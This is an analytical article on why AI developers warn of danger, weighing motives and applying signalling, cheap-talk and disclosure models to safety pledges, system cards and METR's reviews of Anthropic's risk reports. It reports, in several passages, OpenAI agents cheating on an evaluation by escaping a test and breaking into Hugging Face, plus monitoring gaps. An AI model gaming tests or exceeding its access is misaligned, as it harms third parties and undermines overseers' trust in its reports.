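# The economics of AI companies' safety warnings: signalling, demand and regulatory capture

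## What AI companies say about danger, and the motives ascribed to them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often warn publicly that those models could do serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most prominent. Their executives have spoken of cyberattacks, engineered diseases, loss of human control and human extinction, while the companies continue to build and sell the technology. Critics say the warnings sell products, raise the companies' valuations or win them favourable regulation, while the companies' defenders say the people who give the warnings believe them.

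Few companies warn that their products might kill people. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to ask for more research, and that the nuclear power industry has always played down the risk from its reactors. Most large companies today are also silent about the risks of AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks, and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none of them. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, about 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. These figures exclude OpenAI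 and Anthropic, which issue many of the warnings about AI, because they were private companies at the time.

### From GPT-2 to the dispute of autumn 2026

The argument over motives peaked in September and October 2026. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) and *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recount the September events day by day.

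- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a text generator, and holds back the full version for fear of misuse.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and others sign an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful models.
- May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2025: David Sacks, a White House adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear.
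- January 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes the long warning that Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.
- April 2026: Anthropic confines its model Claude Mythos to selected customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, speaks of "fear-based marketing".
- July 2026: OpenAI's software agents escape a test and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some call the episode a marketing stunt, Fortune (2026) notes.
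- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and admits that it finds its systems harder to control.
- 8 September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses the industry of gambling with people's lives.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace of development. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agree within nine hours.
- Mid-September 2026: President Trump calls the alarm a "hoax".
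- 23 September 2026: Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council.
- October 2026: commentators dispute in print whether the warnings are a sales pitch, a bid for regulation or sincere.

### Kinds of communication, and who hears them

Participants in the dispute conflate several things that companies do. One is the danger warning, a public statement by a company that its own model, or AI in general, could cause serious harm. For example, Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

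A safety claim is a statement by a company that it is careful or that its product is safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made one in *An Alien Mind* (2026) when he called Astra "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, meaning more inclined to do the right thing by human standards. Carmakers and airlines often make such claims, which are easy to explain because they lower the harm a buyer expects. A danger warning raises the expected harm, but it may also raise the buyer's opinion of what the product can do.

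In a restricted release, a developer gives a model to selected users but withholds it from the public. A recent example is Claude Mythos, and Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* lists Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among its reported early testers. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, reported that outside testers had found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources unaided. Companies also call for regulation. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable and asked for global standards.

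A single text can combine several kinds of message. In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki warns that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, praises Astra's alignment and asks for mandatory safety standards. Readers who call the whole essay a warning or an advertisement are probably overlooking part of it.

Such statements reach at least five audiences, each with something different to offer the company. Buyers bring revenue, and investors bring capital. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock-market listings that Bensinger and Seetharaman thought could value each at well above $1 trillion. Staff bring skills that they can take elsewhere. The same reporters found employees at both companies increasingly uneasy about the next generation of models, and a company that voices their worry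 may keep more of them. Rivals can offer restraint, which helps a company that wants to slow down without losing its place. Governments can grant contracts, rules, freedom from rules, or legal permission for competitors to coordinate. A warning that an executive writes for legislators also reaches purchasing managers and job applicants, so readers can seldom tell from the text alone whom the company meant to persuade.

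### Externalities and hidden information

Two ideas from economics explain why the warnings are hard to interpret. The first is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. The attack of July 2026 is an example from AI. OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, judged the economic damage minimal but feared that more capable agents with the same dispositions could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

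A company deciding whether to release a model counts all of its own revenue, but it counts harm to strangers only so far as courts, customers or regulators will make it pay. It therefore has a reason to move faster than would be best for everyone, even if its managers fully understand the danger. A company that slows down bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread over the public and rivals that did not slow down. So a company can consistently believe in the danger, keep building, and ask the government to restrain it along with its competitors. But a company that merely wanted to hamper its competitors would make the same request.

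Hidden information exists when one party to a transaction knows something the other cannot observe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance. Outsiders do not know how powerful the next model is, and they know even less about how carefully its maker tested it. A company's warning is therefore worth hearing, but listeners have no easy way to tell whether it is honest or inflated.

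### Five explanations

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, names three cynical explanations for the warnings (hype, distraction and regulatory capture) and rejects all three, concluding that the warnings are sincere. Another possible motive is the wish to appear careful. Others have proposed narrower motives. Kahan (2026), in a Hebrew commentary for the Israeli site ynet, accepts that the dangers are real but points to companies that are burning cash under pressure from investors and open-source competitors. A slowdown would help such companies. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and people in the same company may have different reasons.

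One motive ascribed to AI companies is advertising, with the warning serving as a boast about the product's power. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) describes the inference that a system that could wipe out civilization can surely deal with office email. If that is right, danger warnings should make buyers think better of the product and spend more on it, and companies should time their warnings to their launches. OpenAI's press conference of 3 September fits this account. The company admitted that it was losing some of its ability to control and monitor its systems, and moments later its president announced Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's name for machines with broadly human abilities). But OpenAI's own policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted less alarm. *OpenAI policy chief says AI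 companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported in April that he was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric at a time of personal attacks on them. A company that found fear profitable probably would not ask for that, although Lehane's job is OpenAI's politics and not its sales.

A company might also warn of danger to look like the responsible one in its field, and so attract cautious customers, staff and regulators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the companies treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. If this explanation is right, warnings should come with actions that a careless company would find too burdensome to copy. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access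 is arguably such an action. The endorsements that followed on 12 September, including a three-word one from Musk, did not set anyone apart, because every rival could quickly match them.

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical stories. The term covers regulation that serves the industry it governs, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, makes the charge most bluntly, accusing corporations of "orchestrating a panic" to invite rules that protect existing power. Companies with this aim should ask for rules that they already meet and smaller competitors do not, and should resist any that would bind them. Pachocki's proposal lends the suspicion some support, since he would build the mandatory standards out of commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves. But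 frightening regulators into a shutdown would be a strange way to capture them, and Axios found the companies in "full panic" that September. Their worst case was that they would lose control of the politics altogether and that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections.

The distraction explanation holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI does now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing catastrophe than surveillance or the use of AI in war. If the explanation is right, officials should shift their attention towards remote risks, and the companies should say little about present ones. Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events that fits the first prediction. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed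 AI risks without mentioning societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction framing, and some months later she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events is suggestive but does not establish causation. Figures collected by Saeri and colleagues are evidence against the second prediction. Developers in their sample acknowledged discrimination much more often than misalignment, which they would not do if they were using talk of rogue machines to hide it. But the sample includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so it is a poor test of whether the explanation applies to them.

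The remaining explanation is sincere belief. If executives mean what they say, they should have said it before they had anything to gain, and should say it in private too. Amodei does well on the first test. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with others who worried about it. Commercial interest cannot easily explain a concern he held that early. The companies' conduct is harder to reconcile with sincere belief. OpenAI's stated concerns about Astra did not delay the release, and critics can ask any executive who predicts catastrophe why the company is racing to build the technology. One answer is externalities. Amodei gives another, that abstaining would hand the technology to authoritarian powers. Both answers are coherent, but they also suit a company that intended to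 carry on anyway, so conduct that goes against a company's own interests is better evidence of belief than any argument for continuing.

### Motive and effect

All five explanations concern a company's motive for issuing warnings. The effect of those warnings is a separate question, and critics often take evidence about one for evidence about the other. Serazio avoids this mistake by treating the warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". A warning from an engineer who is truly frightened may still impress a customer, and a cynical warning can fail. For example, even if the warnings of September 2026 were a bid for friendly federal rules, the president first responded by calling the alarm a hoax.

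Evidence of a company's motives would come from old statements, internal documents, and choices made when candour was against its interests. Measuring effects requires figures on sales, share prices or legislation, and an estimate of what they would have been had the company kept quiet. That estimate is the hard part. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider critics' claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading. They found no evidence that the talk caused the rise, and suggest that ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success could have produced both the money and the worry. They add that even if extinction talk did bring in investment, it would not follow that the money drew attention away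 from present harms.

Neither the companies' motives for warning of danger nor the effects of those warnings show whether the danger is real. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, distrusts anything the executives say but still thinks the technology is dangerous enough to need strict regulation. Much of the American public is more trusting. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". One poll cannot show how far the warnings produced that opinion, and people who believe an executive about the danger won't necessarily buy the product.

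## When a safety claim is credible

Outsiders cannot observe how careful a frontier AI developer is, so they have to judge its safety claims by asking whether a careless company would have made the same claims. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in hiring, used-car sales and company accounts. Their answer depends on whether the company does something expensive, merely talks, or provides evidence that others can check.

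### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why employers might pay graduates more even if university taught them nothing useful. Studying is harder for less able people, so the extra pay may be worth the effort only for able ones. If so, only they enrol, and employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability. A costly signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is more difficult or expensive for those who lack it.

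An AI lab might signal care by delaying a release. Suppose a lab gains $60 million if customers and officials believe it is careful, and nothing otherwise. Each week of delay costs a careful lab $5 million and a careless one $12 million. The careful lab loses less because it has tests to run in the meantime and puts some value on the harm it prevents. Customers and officials believe a lab is careful if it waits at least *t* weeks.

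- The careful lab is willing to wait if 60 − 5*t* ≥ 0, which means up to 12 weeks.
- The careless lab is unwilling to copy it if 60 − 12*t* ≤ 0, which means from 5 weeks upwards.

A required delay of 5 to 12 weeks therefore separates the careful lab from the careless one. An eight-week delay would cost the careful lab 40, leaving it 20 ahead, but would cost the careless lab 96 for a prize of 60. If three weeks were enough, both labs would wait, and the public couldn't tell which was careful. If the public demanded fifteen, neither would wait. The separation depends on the difference between the two labs' weekly costs, not on how high those costs are. If a week cost both labs 12, any delay long enough to deter the careless lab would also deter the careful one.

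Signalling may leave even the careful lab worse off. The shortest delay that works costs it 25 and leaves it with 35. If no lab signalled, and the public thought 70% of labs were careful and rewarded every lab in proportion, each would get 42 without waiting. Spence found that education can likewise leave everyone worse off, because some people must study to prove themselves. But the lab may at least use the delay to find faults.

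A bigger difficulty is that the cost of waiting depends on a lab's lead as well as its care. A lab whose rivals are a year behind loses little by holding a model back for two months, but a lab with a rival close behind could lose its market. Suppose a week's delay costs a careful leader 4, a careless leader 5, a careful follower 11 and a careless follower 12. A six-week delay then costs them 24, 30, 66 and 72. If a reputation for care is worth between 30 and 66 to each lab, both leaders wait and neither follower does, so the delay signals a lead rather than care. Anyone who reads it as proof of care rewards the careless leader and marks down the careful follower. Differences in the value of that reputation can mislead in the same way. A careless lab that sells mainly to banks might gain 100 from it and, at a cost of 12 a week, would wait up to eight weeks to get it.

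Delaying a release is better evidence for a safety claim when the company gives up a lead by waiting. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) describes how Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot in 2022 and released it only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, losing the chance to be first. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026, observers had to ask how much it was giving up.

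### Cheap talk

Most safety claims and danger warnings don't delay a product or lose the company a sale. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey rough information, but that it conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

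Suppose a lab's true level of care is a number between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants its trust in the lab to match that level, and the lab wants 0.1 more. Precise, honest reporting cannot last, because if the regulator believed every figure, a lab at 0.5 would report 0.6, and a regulator who knew this would stop believing the figures.

Two vague messages can be credible. Labs that deserve trust below 0.3 admit that they have work to do, and the regulator gives them trust of 0.15, the average for their group. Labs above 0.3 call themselves careful and get 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because a lab there would like trust of 0.4, midway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the lab wanted only 0.01 more trust than it deserved, up to seven distinct messages could be credible. If it wanted 0.25 more, its statements would convey no information.

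The model may explain why companies' safety language is so similar, since in this example the word "careful" covers every lab from 0.3 to 1. It also assumes, rather generously, that a lab does not want far more trust than it deserves. A real developer probably wants as much trust as it can get, in which case its unsupported word should not influence the regulator at all.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses evolutionary game theory to reach a similar conclusion about AI developers. A declaration of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations reliably behave better than those that do not. Rosenstock suggests asking how easily a company could send the signal without behaving as it implies, and whether an honest company could send it and still compete. Rosenstock also warns against assuming that a misleading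 signal must come from a dishonest sender. A company may sincerely publish principles from which outsiders learn nothing, because its careless rivals have published them too.

A company's warning about the dangers of its AI is more believable when the company would lose by being believed, as it might with a legislator considering a ban, than when the listener is an investor who likes powerful products. Public warnings reach both audiences. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can sometimes keep a speaker honest, because an exaggeration that pleases one listener hurts the speaker with the other. This restrains AI companies only to the extent that legislators are ready to act on the warnings.

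### Verifiable disclosure

A company can also publish evidence that others can check. This is called a verifiable disclosure, and the company can choose to withhold it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that companies will reveal almost everything if disclosure is free and lying is impossible.

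In a simple model, every lab has a safety score between 0 and 100, which it can publish or conceal but not falsify. The scores are evenly spread. If no lab published, the public would assume each had the average score, 50, so labs above 50 would publish. The public would then assume the remaining labs had their average score, 25, so labs above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst lab is silent. The public should therefore treat silence as a sign of a low score, because a lab with a better score would have published it.

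Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of publishing, such as the help it gives to competitors. If the cost is worth 15 points, the process stops at a score of 30. A lab with 30 nets 15 by publishing and would also get 15 by staying silent, since that is the average score of labs between 0 and 30. A lab with 25 stays silent even though it is better than the public assumes. Silence is still bad news on average, but the public can no longer infer from it that a lab is among the worst. At a cost of 50 or more, no lab publishes, so the public learns nothing from a lab's silence.

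Two further assumptions often fail for AI. The first is that the public knows the company has the information. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that companies can hide bad results when their silence might mean they have no results at all, and a lab that prefers not to know a result can skip the test. The second is that the public agrees on which results are good. A high score on a test of hacking ability is bad news for a safety official but good news for some customers, so the official cannot tell from a company's silence whether the score was high or low.

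### Which practices fit which model

| Practice | Closest model | Main weakness as evidence of care |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Cheap talk | A careless company can publish the same text |
| Pause commitments | Costly signal, if breaking them is expensive | The company can rewrite them before they fall due |
| System cards and risk reports | Verifiable disclosure, in part | The company chooses the tests, and readers can repeat few of them |
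| Outside evaluation | Verifiable disclosure | The company controls access |
| Delayed release | Costly signal | Delay is cheapest for the company with the largest lead |
| Refused contracts | Costly signal | The publicity may win more business than the refusal loses |

Published principles are the weakest evidence of the six. Suppose a listener thinks a company is as likely to be careful as careless, and that all careful companies and 95% of careless ones publish principles. Seeing the company's principles should then raise the listener's probability that it is careful from 50% to about 51%. Economists call this updated probability the posterior belief.

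A law can make a company's safety promises more credible by requiring it to keep them. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models). But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding commitments on how it uses models internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), Amodei's defence was that the company needed the flexibility.

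In the same reply, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including supporting Senate Bill 53, applying strict filters against biological misuse, delaying Mythos, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions.

In Spence's model, an action is a credible signal only if a company that does not care about safety would lose more by taking it than a company that does. The filters meet that standard fairly well. They turn away some legitimate biologists, and a company unworried about engineered diseases would get little in return, since few customers choose a chatbot for its biological filters. The 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, also on the list, is weaker evidence, because a careless company would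 lose just as much by making it, and it is a sign of generosity or wealth more than of care in building models.

### The weakened pause commitments

Several developers once promised to stop if their models became too dangerous to manage. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Meta, for instance, promised in its policy to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

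The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached agreed danger thresholds. The institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, had asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The reviewers criticised the companies for shifting their standards and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind in particular to reverse the changes.

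The companies' main reason was competition. Some of the four made their pledges depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses the change. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a change Amodei also justified by the need for flexibility. These are respectable reasons, given the externalities involved.

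Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the panel's members have long been worried about advanced AI. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, which are matters of judgement, but less so about the retreat, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of the policies. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further, saying companies now plan to release systems even if this is demonstrably unsafe. The finding does not support that claim, since a company can withdraw a promise to pause without intending to release something it knows to be unsafe. The panel as a whole was more measured. Anthropic still has the best mark for its safety framework on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, a B-, ahead of OpenAI with C+, Google DeepMind with C and Meta with C-.

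The earlier numbers suggest that neither signing a safety pledge nor withdrawing from it distinguishes careful labs from careless ones. Suppose a pledge would require a 20-week pause, which costs a careful lab 100 and a careless one 240. While the danger looks remote, with perhaps a 10% chance of the pledge ever applying, the expected costs are only 10 and 24. Both are below the 60 that a reputation for care is worth, so both labs sign. Once the danger is close, the full cost exceeds 60 even for the careful lab, so both have a reason to withdraw. An observer would have learned something about a lab only if it had kept the pledge when it came due. Four quite different companies retreated within a short period, which also suggests that shared pressure mattered more than the character of any one company.

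Imbrie and colleagues describe a public promise of this sort as "tying hands", because breaking it would damage the company's standing. The companies' promises constrained them only weakly, because each company wrote its own policy and could amend it. The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

A pledge to pause if others pause is easier to keep than an unconditional one, but it is also easy to make, because any rival that carries on releases the company from it. Such a pledge becomes informative when the company helps others check whether it is complying. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2026 that they had slowed part of their models' training to improve safety. Outsiders cannot see inside a training run, so these reports are only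 claims until someone independent can verify them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains at length why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it also contains a good deal of bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed, in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses further admissions, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and gives the company credit for publishing things it could have withheld, so long as it did not leave out the worst.

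Readers of the public report could not tell whether it had. METR was better placed to judge because it had the internal version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

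Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report, and Anthropic could redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers cannot be sure that unfavourable ones would have been published. This review was critical enough to suggest that Anthropic was not using the veto to protect itself, at least on this occasion.

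METR had already shown that it would disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. METR (2026) had much less evidence in June, when it tested the model Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, and it relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

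Access improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. It explained that the company could not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. The first results appeared in November and showed how large Verrecchia's disclosure cost can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. But METR now had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that the missing evidence existed, which they must know before they can infer anything from its absence.

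Deeper access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic said in public and in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

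Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any powers it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions would not exclude the kind of friendships that Gyges thinks would disqualify a financial auditor. However, METR's reviews were harsher than would be expected if those ties had made it lenient. The objection about powers is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging review, though it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

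Grossman and Milgrom's economic models assume that evidence, once disclosed, shows whether a claim is true. Even a fully independent auditor may not have such evidence about AI safety. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the existing tests. An auditor working inside Anthropic can confirm that the company ran its tests and reported them honestly, but a model may pass all of them and still be unsafe.

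## How a warning of danger could raise demand

A danger warning can advertise a product when the ability that makes the product dangerous also makes it useful. An AI model that can break into a bank's computers can probably help the bank find its weak points, and one that can help a terrorist with virology could also help a vaccine laboratory. A buyer who learns of the danger therefore learns something about what the model could do at work, even if the company did not intend the warning as marketing.

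### Danger as evidence of ability

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a buyer thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being top-tier and a 70% chance of being ordinary. Suppose also that 80% of top-tier models have some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, but only 20% of ordinary ones do. If the developer warns that its model has this ability and outside testers verify the finding, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the model is top-tier should rise from 30% to about 63%.

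Among 100 such models, 30 would be top-tier, and 24 of these would have the dangerous ability. So would 14 of the 70 ordinary ones. A buyer who knows only that a model has the ability should therefore put the chance that it is top-tier at 24 in 38, or 63%:

P(top-tier | finding) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If a top-tier model is worth 100 to the buyer, an ordinary one is worth 40, and the buyer initially sees a 30% chance that the model is top-tier, its expected value before the warning is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. After the warning, the expected value is about 78. The buyer would therefore pay up to about 20 more, even though the warning might alarm everyone else.

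If the tests instead find nothing dangerous, the chance that the model is top-tier drops to about 10% and its expected value drops to 46. Averaged over both results, the expected value is still 58, so a company cannot raise demand just by testing. It gains only if it publicises alarming results but not reassuring ones, and buyers draw no conclusion when it publishes nothing.

The gain also depends on how much buyers already know. If they were 90% sure that the model was top-tier, the same verified warning would raise its expected value only from 94 to 98. Warnings should therefore raise demand most for unreleased models and models from little-known developers, and lose their effect once customers can try the product.

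Some dangers are not evidence that a model is good. If ordinary models ignore instructions as often as top-tier ones do, a warning about disobedience leaves the buyer's estimate of the chance that the model is top-tier at 30% and adds a reason not to buy. Some incidents show both useful skill and unwanted behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The break-in took skill that a customer might want, but no customer would want a model to use that skill to cheat.

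### When the gain disappears

The example assumes that outsiders verified the finding. Suppose labs can warn without evidence, and half of those with nothing to report do so. Then 90% of top-tier labs and 60% of ordinary ones issue warnings, and a warning raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that a lab is top-tier only to 39% and the expected value to 63. If every lab warns, the estimate stays at 30% and the value at 58, because a warning no longer helps the buyer distinguish top-tier labs from ordinary ones.

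A statement that AI in general might end humanity is cheap talk of this kind, because any developer can make it and it gives no information about that developer's own model. It might persuade some people that AI as a whole is powerful, but the developer's competitors would gain as much from that as the developer.

The gain also vanishes if the buyer bears the harm. Suppose the dangerous ability creates a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, in the same units as before. The expected loss is 20, which cancels the gain if it falls on the buyer. If it falls on strangers and no court would make the buyer pay, the buyer can ignore it and the model still looks worth 78. This is the externality problem again, so strict liability for customers would reduce a warning's advertising value.

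A customer can fear that AI will cause human extinction and still have no selfish reason to avoid buying it, even though extinction would kill the customer too. One more subscription hardly changes the risk, and a person faces the same danger whether or not they subscribe.

A warning that an AI model could replace office workers threatens the workers, but their employer, who is often the buyer, may expect the model to lower costs. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks selling by fear is absurd. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a company whose "Cursed Microwave" cooks food perfectly but paralyses its owners, so that they can never work again. The joke works because the microwave injures the family that buys it, so it doesn't cover the case of an employer buying AI that might replace employees.

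### Airlines

Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, and a crash is no evidence that an aircraft is fast or comfortable, so airlines have nothing to gain from danger warnings. Most avoid even safety claims, although Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that in standard economic models rival airlines earn more if they offer different levels of safety, because they then compete less on price. Passengers cannot tell how safe one mainstream airline is compared with another, so they will not pay extra for a safer one. Boasting about a low crash rate would also remind people of crashes, and might reduce demand for all airlines. Airlines instead hint at safety, for example by praising the experience of their mechanics.

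Richard Popp's *Commercial pacification*, a history of American airline advertising from the 1920s to the 1970s, describes how the advertising industry treated fear of flying as a marketing problem. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), which recounts Popp's research, says that by the 1930s unwritten rules kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of the advertisements. But airlines openly advertised their safety records in the 1930s and 1940s, according to the aviation blog Fly the Branded Skies, when surveys found that fear was the main thing keeping people from flying. An airline probably loses little by mentioning a danger its customers are already thinking about.

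Gioino thinks Amodei is making a mistake that airlines learned to avoid, because each time he presents Anthropic as the safe company he implies that AI is unsafe. That may be right about the general public, but it applies less well to businesses. Gioino also reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. Talk of crashes may lose sales for every airline because nervous passengers can drive instead. But a company that has already decided to buy AI is only choosing between developers, so a reputation for safety may influence its choice.

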